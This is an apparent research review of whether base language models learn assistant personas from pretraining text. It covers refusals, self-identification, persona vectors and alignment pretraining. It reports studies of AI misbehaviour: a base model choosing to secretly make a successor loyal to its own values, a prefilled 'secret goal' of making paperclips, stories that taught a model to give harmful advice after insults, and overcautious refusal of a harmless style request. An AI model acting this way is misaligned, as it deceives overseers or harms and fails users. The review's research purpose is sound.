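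When the researchers added Vicuna's introduction, two sentences describing an assistant, to the prompt, Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100%. However, many of the replies were "incompetent refusals", replies stating that the model doesn't understand the request or can't help. A score based on opening phrases can't separate these from refusals on moral grounds, because both may begin with "I'm sorry".

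The word "assistant" in a prompt may make a base model more likely to produce refusals. Human and fictional assistants turned down improper requests long before chatbots existed, and one commenter pointed out that a model would probably predict that a "henchman" would have fewer scruples. Replacing the label with other job titles would test this. If the refusals depended on the label, they would be part of a character that the prompt had introduced.

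Instruction data in pretraining is a plausible explanation for Qwen's behavior. Qwen2's developers included such data, and a commenter suspected they had done the same for Qwen 1.5. The base model also handles the chat template well, which supports this explanation because ordinary web pages seldom contain conversations in that format.

Safety filtering could raise the refusal rate without adding any generated text. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Suppose a corpus contains 100 human-written replies to harmful requests, of which 80 comply and 20 refuse. If a filter removes 70 of the compliant replies, refusals rise from 20% to 67% of the remainder. A commenter who had proposed filtering as the main explanation later withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 refused too.

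LLaMA 1 may also have been blunt because it was less capable. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the model sometimes just repeated the instruction. But the Qwen model had a fourteenth as many parameters and still wrote refusals in a chatbot's style. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, though newer training methods might.

In their replies, the researchers accepted that they knew too little about how Qwen and Gemma had been pretrained, and added this to the post's limitations. They maintained that LLaMA 1 was a pure base model. Participants also debated what "base model" means. One side argued that the newer models had still only learned to predict the next word. The other agreed that this was the training objective, but objected that private instruction data and synthetic text were no longer "the internet".

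Later experiments deliberately changed the pretraining text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared a baseline model with models that were also trained on safety reflections during pretraining. On a test designed to elicit harmful completions from base models, attempts succeeded 9.9% of the time against the baseline, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against two versions of the method. None of the models had been post-trained, so pretraining data alone can make a base model more cautious.

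*Safety Pretraining* (2025) introduced RefuseWeb, a dataset of dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. The dialogues often use personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher" instead of the labels "User" and "Assistant". A model trained on them may learn to refuse in conversations that mention no assistant. A tester who didn't know about the dataset could easily mistake this habit for the model's own character, since the context wouldn't seem to call for it. Such training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, a model from this line of work, declined to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

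### Answering questions without a prompt to do so

Assistants refuse some requests, but a more basic habit is answering a question instead of continuing the document in some other way. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every question. The 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate, so the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". Both DeepSeek-V3-Base and Llama 3.1 8B answered more often after an introduction describing a conversation between a user and an assistant.

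The researchers then scored the mathematical versions of Qwen2.5 on five benchmarks, using different prompts. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Description of a conversation between a user and an assistant | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| The question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

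Researchers usually get answers from a base model by showing it worked examples, but here the question alone worked much better. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers pretrained on questions and answers joined into continuous text. The developers did use question-answer pairs from a chat model at that stage. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes Qwen2.5's instruction-following to synthetic pretraining data, and warns that these models "may not represent base models in diverse scenarios". Neither study tested its explanation by training a model without the data.

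A model with a general assistant character should do well when the prompt describes an assistant, but the 7-billion-parameter model failed almost completely. That prompt also required special tags around the reasoning and the answer, which may have caused part of the failure. Even so, the model behaved much more like a predictor that had learned one layout than like an assistant that answers whenever asked.

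DeepSeek-V3-Base tended not to answer questions presented on their own, but it had another habit associated with newer chatbots. When the prompt described an assistant, it sometimes interrupted its calculations with remarks such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". People also write this way when solving problems, so the remarks alone don't show where the model learned them. They do show that testing a base model for one chat habit can't establish whether it has others.

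A base model's ability to use a chat template is also an unreliable test for generated text in its pretraining data. The base models of Qwen 1.5 and, in a distillation study discussed below, Qwen2.5 7B could use one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given one, and concluded that the chat format is a product of post-training. That conclusion is too general, given the two earlier Qwen models. Qwen3's developers also used trillions of generated tokens in pretraining, so a model's failure with a template doesn't show that its corpus was free of generated text. The developers may have stored the questions and answers without the template's markers.

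With a plain question prompt, the same Qwen3 base model wrote coherently enough to compare with its chat version on introspective questions. The word "experience" appeared in 15% of the base model's replies and 35% of the chat version's. "Philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat version's replies, but its rate in the base model's was below the study's noise level of 9%. Post-training seems to have made an existing way of talking more common, although some of the difference may come from the different prompts the two models received.

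### A search for the assistant's formula

Šekrst investigated where chatbots' statements about themselves come from, using models whose developers had released checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). She tested 34 checkpoints of Pythia 410M and 32 of the base version of OLMo 2 1B, along with two checkpoints of a larger Pythia model and three post-trained versions of OLMo 2. OLMo 2's corpus, unlike Pythia's, includes some chatbot transcripts. She finalized the set of forty test items after a pilot.

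Some items measured the probability of the next word. For the most important one, which began "As an AI language model, I don't have", she compared six possible continuations: "feelings", "emotions", "opinions", "access", "hands" and "data". Other items put ten questions about inner life into each of five frames. The bare frame used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and in the fiction frame, someone put the question to a chatbot in a story. The quotation frame contained a sentence and a question about what had generated it. The third-person frame described someone asking a model the question, and the negated frame opened with a statement to the model that it had no inner life. At each checkpoint, she sampled 25 continuations for every combination of question and frame, 1,250 in all.

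She also counted phrases in the two pretraining corpora and in two collections used to post-train OLMo 2. The instruction mix contains example dialogues, and the preference mix contains pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Instruction mix | Preference mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
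| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Contrary to Šekrst's prediction, OLMo 2 did not pick up the chatbot formula from newer web text. The probability of "feelings" stayed near zero through four trillion tokens, ending that stage at 0.0013, while "access" had 0.96. Pythia ended up with nearly the same preference for "access", though its corpus never contained the opening phrase. Both models were apparently completing an ordinary English sentence about things people don't have. After the developers fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" rose to 0.25, nearly 200 times as high.

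Concentration and timing seem to explain this jump better than the total number of occurrences. The formula appears 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the instruction mix, only about 2.3 times as many. But the occurrences in Dolma are spread over 2.6 trillion tokens of every kind of writing, while those in the instruction mix are in a small collection that the model was trained on last, with the assistant as the speaker.

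The test item has weaknesses, though. Chatbots often say they don't have "personal opinions", but "personal" wasn't among the six options. "Access" is a poor sign of human writing, since the table shows that chatbots use it very often. The phrase counts also don't cover the words that follow the full opening in Dolma. A perfect predictor would have learned those words however rare the opening, so the flat curve may partly reflect what a small model fails to learn from a few hundred examples.

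In the free continuations, Pythia 410M described itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 cases, all of them accidental on inspection. OLMo 2's base model did so in 1.9% of its 40,000. Of these, 74% came in the fiction frame, where the rate was about 7%, compared with 0.8% in the bare frame. References to AI in the third person, such as a report of what a chatbot replied, appeared in 29% of all the continuations.

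Šekrst interprets the base model as having learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, without making that voice its default. We would expect this on the pure-predictor account, because a predictor continuing a story in which a chatbot has just been asked a question should write the chatbot's reply.

Newer web text may have helped OLMo 2 play this part, but the comparison with Pythia can't establish that, because OLMo 2 is also larger and was trained on far more text. Phrases that depict talking machines, such as "the chatbot said", occur 1,415 times in Dolma and 138 times in the Pile. Dolma is nearly seven times as large, however, so the rates are closer, at 0.54 and 0.36 per billion tokens.

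The base model's answers about its inner life also changed with the frame. At the end of the main pretraining stage, it wrote a denial in 54% of continuations in the negated frame and 10% in the quotation frame. The classifier counted common words such as "no" and "don't" as denials, so the percentages are not very informative, but the 43-point spread appeared early in training and persisted. Pythia's spread was about as wide. A model with a stable view of itself should vary much less, at least between frames containing the same question.

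The models in this study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the version of Dolma that Šekrst searched is a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual pretraining mixture. Searching for exact phrases also misses transcripts that don't use them. The finding is therefore about self-description in a small model and doesn't show how much of a chatbot's style the model had absorbed.

### Base models that give another model's name

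Another kind of evidence comes from base models that introduce themselves as ChatGPT. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat such mistakes as signs of distillation, or training on another model's output. They started with 50 questions on topics such as who developed the model, and used an automated tool to search for prompts that would make it contradict the facts. Another model judged the answers. Under the "strict" score, an answer counted only if the tested model claimed to be another known model.

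| Model | Strict score, base version | Strict score, post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more distilled than post-trained ones. This can't be literally true, because each post-trained model started as the base model it was compared with and then received further training. Post-training can hide the traces of another model's text by teaching the assistant its own name, but it can't reduce the amount of such text in the pretraining data.

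The score measures something closer to how well a model has learned its official identity. A base model has rarely been able to learn this, because the web contains few statements by a model that hasn't been released yet. If the prompt asks an AI assistant who made it, a pure predictor will name each developer about as often as that developer appears in similar passages, and for models of this period the best-known answer was OpenAI. A model would learn that answer from generated transcripts, but also from news articles that people wrote about ChatGPT.

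Even human text from before ChatGPT may lead models to misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 released models, found that 38 gave another model's name at least once. A commenter on the survey reported that models with older training data sometimes claimed to be Siri or Alexa if their fine-tuning hadn't given them a name. People had written most of what such a model could have learned about Siri, but the strict score would presumably count the answer as a sign of distillation. The report is anecdotal, but it is consistent with a model predicting a likely name when it hasn't been given one.

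The score also missed a known case of distillation. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Lee and colleagues describe as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, didn't get the highest score. The model usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI, and the score didn't count these answers as contradictions. The researchers suspect that Phi-4's developers had curated the data about its identity. A low score can therefore result from curated data as well as from independent training.

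Some of the prompts may have suggested the wrong answer, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some contain strong hints or role-play. Their "hard" score therefore counts an answer only if it includes an identity-related word and the prompt doesn't. This lowered DeepSeek-V3's result from 0.25 to 0.07. They give only strict scores for the base models, so it's unclear how much of the gap in the table would remain on the hard score. Their other measure, which compares the style and content of replies with GPT-4o's, might have helped, but they applied it only to post-trained models.

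Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) explained such mistakes differently in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. Seven of the 27 models they tested misstated their identity, which they attributed to hallucination because the models' outputs were otherwise quite unlike one another. That is good evidence against one company having renamed another's model. It doesn't rule out contamination, because a model could learn the name "ChatGPT" from scattered web pages and still produce distinctive text. Li and colleagues also note that a model without training on its identity may draw on pretraining text that mentions other models.

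A wrong name is still useful evidence about the training data when it appears with other chat habits. When prompted with a chat template, the base version of Qwen2.5 7B held normal conversations and often called itself GPT. A model could learn the name from news articles, but it is less likely to learn from them how to converse in that format. Instruction data or chat transcripts in the corpus are therefore the more plausible source for this model.

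### Why these results are compatible

The kind of text in the pretraining data explains part of the difference between Qwen and OLMo 2. OLMo 2 could learn the stock chatbot phrase only from stray web text, where it is extremely rare. Qwen's developers deliberately included text from post-trained models in pretraining, at least from Qwen2 onwards, and much of it was formatted as questions and answers.

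OLMo 2's pretraining did end with some instruction data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pool for its mid-training phase held 17 billion tokens of Flan, a collection of standard language tasks phrased as instructions. Šekrst tested eight checkpoints from this phase, and the probability of "feelings" never rose above 0.0021. Flan's tasks rarely require an assistant to talk about itself, so a model could learn from them to answer questions without learning to call itself an AI.

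*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on OLMo 2's successor, lists 1.1 billion tokens of Tulu 3 example dialogues in a 100-billion-token mid-training mix. OLMo 2's instruction mix was a variant of the same collection. If the formula is as common in these dialogues as in the ones Šekrst counted, it occurs about 29 times per billion tokens across the whole mid-training mix, about 100 times the rate in Dolma. The finding that OLMo 2's base model hadn't learned the formula may therefore not hold for Olmo 3, even though the developers call both of them base models.

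Some developers now release more than one kind of base model. Arcee AI released *Trinity Large* both as a base model trained on the full 17 trillion tokens and as TrueBase, which stopped at 10 trillion, before the developers added instruction data. The announcement calls TrueBase "what many would consider a true base model". Despite the name, its training data may still include web pages rewritten by a model.

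The prompts also differed. The tests of refusals and names mostly used a template or label to cast the model as an assistant, while only one of Šekrst's five frames invited it to speak as a chatbot. This difference can greatly affect the results. In one of her control experiments, OLMo 2 fine-tuned on example dialogues described itself as an AI in 31% of continuations with the chat template but only 7% without it, compared with 1.8% for the base model. In the bare frame, the fine-tuned model denied having an inner life about as often as the base model did.

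That fine-tuned model had learned to describe itself as an assistant would, but a tester who used only plain text would have seen little of this. Plain prompts can thus miss habits that a base model acquired from instruction data. Conversely, a chat template can bring out an assistant that the model would never have produced in other contexts.

The mixture over speakers that Kang and colleagues use clarifies the distinction. A model can learn what an assistant would say, $p(u \mid c, z)$, without giving the assistant much probability as the speaker, $p(z \mid c)$. That is enough to play an assistant as a character, but the assistant is the model's default voice only if it is also a probable speaker across contexts that don't call for one. Pythia and LLaMA 1 could play an assistant that refuses, with little or no chatbot text in their pretraining data. OLMo 2 could play a chatbot in a story.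 Qwen2.5 comes closer to having a default because it answered every bare mathematics question, although even a bare question calls for an answer.

None of these studies had a base model continue a diary, a letter or a forum argument, where an assistant's voice would be out of place. If a persona is a voice that stays the same across contexts, even the final, post-trained version of OLMo 2 hardly had one in Šekrst's tests. When she asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human life, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. When she asked whether it was conscious, it said no 23 times out of 25, but when she told it to ignore its guidelines, it said yes 19 times.

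## Whether human-written text alone can produce persona-like traits

Pythia and LLaMA 1 refused some harmful requests even though their pretraining data contained little or no chatbot text, so a base model can learn part of an assistant's behaviour from human writing. Possible sources are text by or about helpful people, such as teachers and advice columnists, and text about AI, such as science fiction, news reports and AI safety research. Model-generated text is a third possible source of an assistant-like voice.

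### What each source can supply

Some traits point to one source more than the others. Stock phrases such as "as an AI language model" come from chatbots. A secret plan to make paperclips comes from human writing about AI, where it is a standard example of a dangerous goal. When Marks and colleagues started a response by Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

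When a model claims to have a body, that suggests the claim came from human writing by or about people. Marks and colleagues also mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business. The model promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Chatbots usually write that they have no body, so chat transcripts are an unlikely source for this claim. Both examples come from post-trained models, but the traits seem to be left over from pretraining text. Patience, politeness and clear explanation are weaker evidence of where a persona came from, because all three sources contain plenty of them.

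The source of a persona-like trait also affects which fidelity tests a model fails. The distribution of human text, $h$, includes stories about robots and answers from patient experts. Suppose a corpus is entirely human-written and 60% of its replies to how-to questions come from patient experts. A perfect predictor sounds like a patient expert on 60% of such questions and still matches held-out human text exactly. It fails only if the tester compares it with a random sample of people, many of whom wouldn't know the answer. So if a perfect predictor differs from the human part of its corpus, the difference can come only from generated text, whereas a difference from survey respondents can come from any of the three sources.

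The evidence is hard to sort because a text's author and subject can differ. For example, a person can write a story about a chatbot, or a chatbot can write one about a human teacher. In the experiments below that add text to a model's training data, language models wrote the added text. These experiments can show which subjects influence a model, but not whether human writing on the same subjects would have the same effect.

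### Helpful people and the assistant direction

Lu and colleagues pushed two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, along an assistant direction taken from the instruction-tuned versions of the same models. To find the direction in each instruction-tuned model, they subtracted its average activations when playing other roles from its average activations as the default assistant.

As the push grew stronger, both base models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the direction comes mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training associates it with being an AI.

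The human occupations are some evidence for this conclusion. If the base models had learned the direction mainly from chat transcripts, the push would probably produce more speakers who call themselves AI systems. But an opening such as "My job is to" already suggests a human speaker. People also use chatbots to write web pages for therapists and consultants, so generated text contains many helpful human speakers too.

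Google and Meta released these models in the summer of 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT, and their corpora could include such pages. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out generated text as a source. Repeating it on a vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen date, could rule that out.

### Character traits early in pretraining

If a model represents character traits before it has read much generated text, human writing becomes their more likely source. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 checkpoints of the base model OLMo-3-7B, ranging from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens into training, for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour.

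At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model descriptions of a man called Alex, some with the trait and others with its opposite, and had it continue sentences about what Alex would do. A second model judged which continuations were coherent and showed the intended character. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of continuations. The researchers then added this vector to the model's activations while it continued new sentences about Alex without a description, and measured how much more often the trait appeared.

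Usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. Evil was easy to induce early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. At 21 billion tokens, the model completed a sentence about Alex's business competitors with the claim that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector added, the completion became that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them. Random vectors of the same size had little effect. Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, already had vectors at its earliest available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens or 1.4% of pretraining.

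OLMo-3-7B could not have learned these traits from the example dialogues added in mid-training, because that phase came trillions of tokens later. But the general pretraining mix includes web pages from after ChatGPT's release. If 1% of the first 13 billion tokens were model-generated, the model would already have trained on 130 million such tokens. Explicit chatbot self-description would have been much rarer. At the rate Šekrst found in the earlier Dolma corpus, "as an AI language model" would have occurred about four times in those 13 billion tokens.

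Most of these vectors still probably come from human text, since evil, rude and funny characters are common in fiction and forums but unusual in chatbots' output. Sycophancy is the exception, because chatbots are known for it.

The evidence from Moskvoretskii and colleagues supports the claim that pretraining teaches a model to represent traits. This is weaker than their own summary, "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". Any good predictor of stories needs to represent traits, and it can do so without favouring one of the characters. Without steering, the final base model's continuations scored below 2 out of 100 for evil on average. Steering with the vector extracted from character descriptions raised the average to about 14.

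The evil vectors also differed depending on whether the researchers extracted them from descriptions, dialogues or stories. Their pairwise cosine similarity was below 0.5, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. Each vector still induced evil in the other two kinds of text, so they have something in common, but they are weak evidence for one fixed character behind everything the model writes.

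### Writing about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports the most direct test of how writing about AI affects a base model. It compares four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in how much their training data discussed AI and how the AI systems described there behaved.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters on AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, the one that goes against the developers' intentions.

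| Training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The comparison between the first two rows comes closest to isolating the effect of human writing about AI. Most of the training data was DCLM, a collection of web pages from before 2023, when chatbots had written very little online. A blocklist removed 9.3% of it, including general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The filtered model chose the misaligned action 14 to 18 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one. Mid-training used some newer data, which may have included generated text, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate human writing.

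Tice and colleagues presented the two actions in both orders, so a model with no preference would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained on unfiltered data chose it 45% of the time, which is close to indifferent. Human writing about AI seems to have weakened a preference for the aligned action rather than created a preference for the misaligned one.

The filtered model was trained on little text about how AI systems behave, yet it chose the aligned action on most questions. It may have drawn on text about how decent people behave, which would make human characters the source of its aligned choices. Alternatively, the billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in its mid-training data may have trained it to pick respectable-sounding answers.

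GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and several open models wrote the text added in the last two rows, about 15 million documents including mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. Text about aligned AI reduced misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, while text about misaligned AI increased them by only 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions.

One per cent of a corpus can have such a large effect because it is concentrated in a few contexts. For each article question, the models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose well, so the generated share $w(x)$ must have been far above 1% in those contexts. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so the drop from 40% to 6% there shows that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular dilemmas.

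Adding the documents only in mid-training, or in a short extra phase afterwards, changed the base model's choices more than adding about ten times as many throughout pretraining. Similarly, OLMo 2 picked up the chatbot formula from a small collection of dialogues at the end of training. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

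The effect of text about aligned AI lasted through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on this text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The results for text about misaligned AI are less consistent than Marks and colleagues suggest in their summary. After post-training, the model trained on it throughout pretraining behaved better than the unfiltered model. The harm lasted only when the documents came late in training.

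The prompt always cast the model as an AI assistant, so the experiment measured the probability of what that character would say, $p(u \mid c, z)$ in the mixture over speakers, and not the probability that the assistant would be the speaker, $p(z \mid c)$. Writing about AI can therefore shape the assistant's character, but the study gives no evidence that it makes a base model speak as an assistant when nothing in the prompt calls for one.

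### Traits from human characters in stories

An assistant can also take on traits from characters who are not AI systems. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short stories in which one person helps another, then tested the models in ordinary chats. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, and in 100 of them (1.7%) the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user was polite. When GPT-4.1 was instead trained on 6,000 stories without harmful advice, it gave such advice in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

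A model can also pick up traits that its training stories only imply. In a second experiment, the helper always gave good advice on spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested pleasure or reluctance. After training on 4,000 such stories, Kimi-K2.6, an open model, chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time if the characters had seemed to like spreadsheets and 16% if they had seemed to dislike them, compared with 43% if the narration was neutral.

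The assistant was more likely to adopt habits from characters who resembled it. In one dataset of 8,000 stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. On average across this version and one with the animals swapped, the assistant picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. It also adopted habits more often from characters with a Yale sweatshirt or a Stanford mug (49.6%) than from those associated with less prestigious universities (21.7%).

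These results show that helpful human characters can influence an assistant. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not have a significantly greater effect, so a character's behavior seems to have mattered more than whether it was an AI.

It is less clear how much ordinary human writing produces persona-like traits during pretraining. Language models wrote the stories used in the experiments, and most of the experiments used post-trained models that already had an assistant persona. The stories also came at the very end of training and repeated the same habit hundreds or thousands of times, which novels and forum posts don't do. When the researchers fine-tuned a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, they first had to show it sample dialogues to elicit a helpful or dismissive persona. Each persona largely took on the habits of the characters it resembled, but the effect was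 substantially weaker when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining data.

### Self-description before and after post-training

If pretraining text had already given base models an assistant's character, post-training should change their self-descriptions relatively little. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. One of their scales measures how far a model claims a warm and meaningful inner life. It has 24 statements, such as "Even little things can make me happy", and scores run from 0 to 1.

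The score was higher after post-training in 62 of the 67 pairs. The average increase across all 67 was 0.20, and the average change was positive for each of the 11 organisations that made the models. Across the wider sample, the median was 0.47 for base models and 0.66 for post-trained ones. The two groups hardly overlapped, as a base model at the 90th percentile scored 0.58, about the same as a post-trained model at the 10th percentile.

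The median base model scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 that random answers would produce, so it shows no clear warmth. Because random answers score 0.5 rather than zero, the fact that 0.47 is about 70% of 0.66 doesn't mean that base models have about 70% of the warm persona. Taken at face value, the study suggests that most of this self-description comes from post-training. That fits the pure-predictor account, since almost anyone could have filled in a questionnaire that gives no information about the respondent.

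The size of the change is uncertain, however, because the answer format changed along with the model. Post-trained models received the questions in their chat templates and answered freely, while base models received plain text and could answer only with numbers on the answer scale. In a pilot test with a base model, only about 5% of the answers were usable with a chat template and about 50% with unrestricted plain text.

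Plisiecki and colleagues treat this confound as unavoidable because base models can't follow chat templates. But they could have tested the post-trained models in the base models' format. If a difference remained when both kinds of model had the same plain prompt and restricted answers, it would be much stronger evidence of a change in the model.

Some of the increase may also reflect a greater tendency to agree with anything. On a second scale, which measures distress and loss of control, the post-trained models agreed more with statements about being overwhelmed and also with statements about staying calm. On the warmth scale, agreement raises the score for 20 statements and lowers it for 4. If agreement with every statement rose by 0.15, the score would rise by

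$$\frac{20 - 4}{24} \times 0.15 = 0.10,$$

which is half the observed change. Individual base models show the same problem. A model that strongly disagreed with everything would score 0.17, and the base version of OLMo 2 13B scored 0.14.

Scores by model family don't show a clear effect of generated text. The six Qwen3 base models averaged 0.42, slightly below the median for base models, even though their corpus contained trillions of generated tokens. The two Olmo 3 base models, whose mid-training included chatbot dialogues, scored 0.53 and 0.51, while the three OLMo 2 base models scored between 0.14 and 0.41. The Olmo comparison fits the hypothesis that chatbot text makes base models describe themselves more warmly, but the Qwen3 scores don't. Each model answered each statement only once, so differences of this size could be partly noise.

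### What the persona selection model predicts

Marks and colleagues propose the persona selection model as a general account of where an assistant's character comes from. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real and fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this account is correct, a base model should have a large repertoire of characters, and the context should determine which one speaks. It should be able to play an assistant, but it should have no character that persists when the context changes.

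Even post-trained models often behave this way outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without any chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a data file and continued with the file's technical details. One exception is the coin-flip prompts, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task but its base model did not.

Finding generated text in a corpus wouldn't be evidence against the persona selection model. Earlier chatbots are among the characters a base model can learn, and Marks and colleagues suggest that each generation of chatbots adds to a concept of an AI assistant that later generations can build on. They would therefore expect a base model trained on such text to sound like an assistant in chat-like contexts. A base model that used the assistant's voice far more often than its corpus did would be harder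 to explain.

However, contamination weakens some of the evidence that assistants get their human-like traits directly from human writing. Marks and colleagues argue that assistants express frustration or joy, apparently without being trained to, because they draw on human characters. But a newer model could have learned these expressions from an older chatbot, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the expressions may imitate "previous generation AI assistants". Both explanations fit the persona selection model, because in both cases the trait comes from pretraining text. We therefore can't use that model to determine which of the three sources a trait came from.

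The results in *Story Imprinting* don't fit easily with the idea that a model picks up traits by inferring what type of character the Assistant is. A habit of mentioning bees doesn't belong to any recognisable type of character, and a story about two people gives no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like. *Story Imprinting* instead suggests that a habit learned in one context carries over to other contexts that the model represents similarly, whoever is speaking.

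If that is right, contamination could have a wider effect than it would in a perfect predictor. An assistant's habits, learned from chat transcripts, might spread to advice columns and forum answers because the model represents their authors as similar to the assistant. The base model's advice columns and forum answers would then sound more like an assistant than those in its corpus. A test on held-out text from the corpus would detect this as miscalibration. A researcher might take it as evidence of a character that the corpus can't explain, even though generated text in the corpus caused it.

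## What published fidelity comparisons can still show

Several recent studies have found that base models match people better than post-trained models do, at least on some measures. The base models they tested all came out after ChatGPT, and none of the studies measured how much generated text was in the pretraining data. That text can't explain the main results, because the researchers compared each base model with its own post-trained version, which shares the same pretraining data. It could explain differences between base models from different years.

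### What a shared corpus rules out

A post-trained model starts from its base model's parameters, so both have learned from the same pretraining corpus. Any difference between them must come from post-training or from how the researchers tested them.

Contamination can still change the size of the difference between a base model and its post-trained version. On the question that 60% of people and 95% of chatbots answer with "yes", a post-trained model that answers exactly as chatbots do is at distance 0.35 from people. A base model that perfectly predicts its corpus is at distance 0 if the corpus is purely human, so the gap is 0.35. If 70% of the corpus text in that context is generated, the base model is at 0.245 and the gap shrinks to 0.105. A small gap may therefore mean that post-training changed little, or that the base model already answered like an assistant.

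Experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that the pretraining corpus may also affect how easily post-training changes a model. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows the effect of post-training given that corpus, and the effect might be larger or smaller with a corpus that contains less model-generated text.

### Perplexity on conversations

Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict what a person says next in a conversation. They used Reddit threads, two collections of people's chats with language models (WildChat and LMSYS-Chat), and two sets of conversations between people planning a trip or making a booking. Each model scored both the person's actual reply and one it had generated. The table gives the perplexities for four of the pairs.

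| Model | Reddit, human reply | Reddit, own reply | WildChat, human reply | WildChat, own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 12.9 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, post-trained | 32.2 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
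| Qwen3 14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

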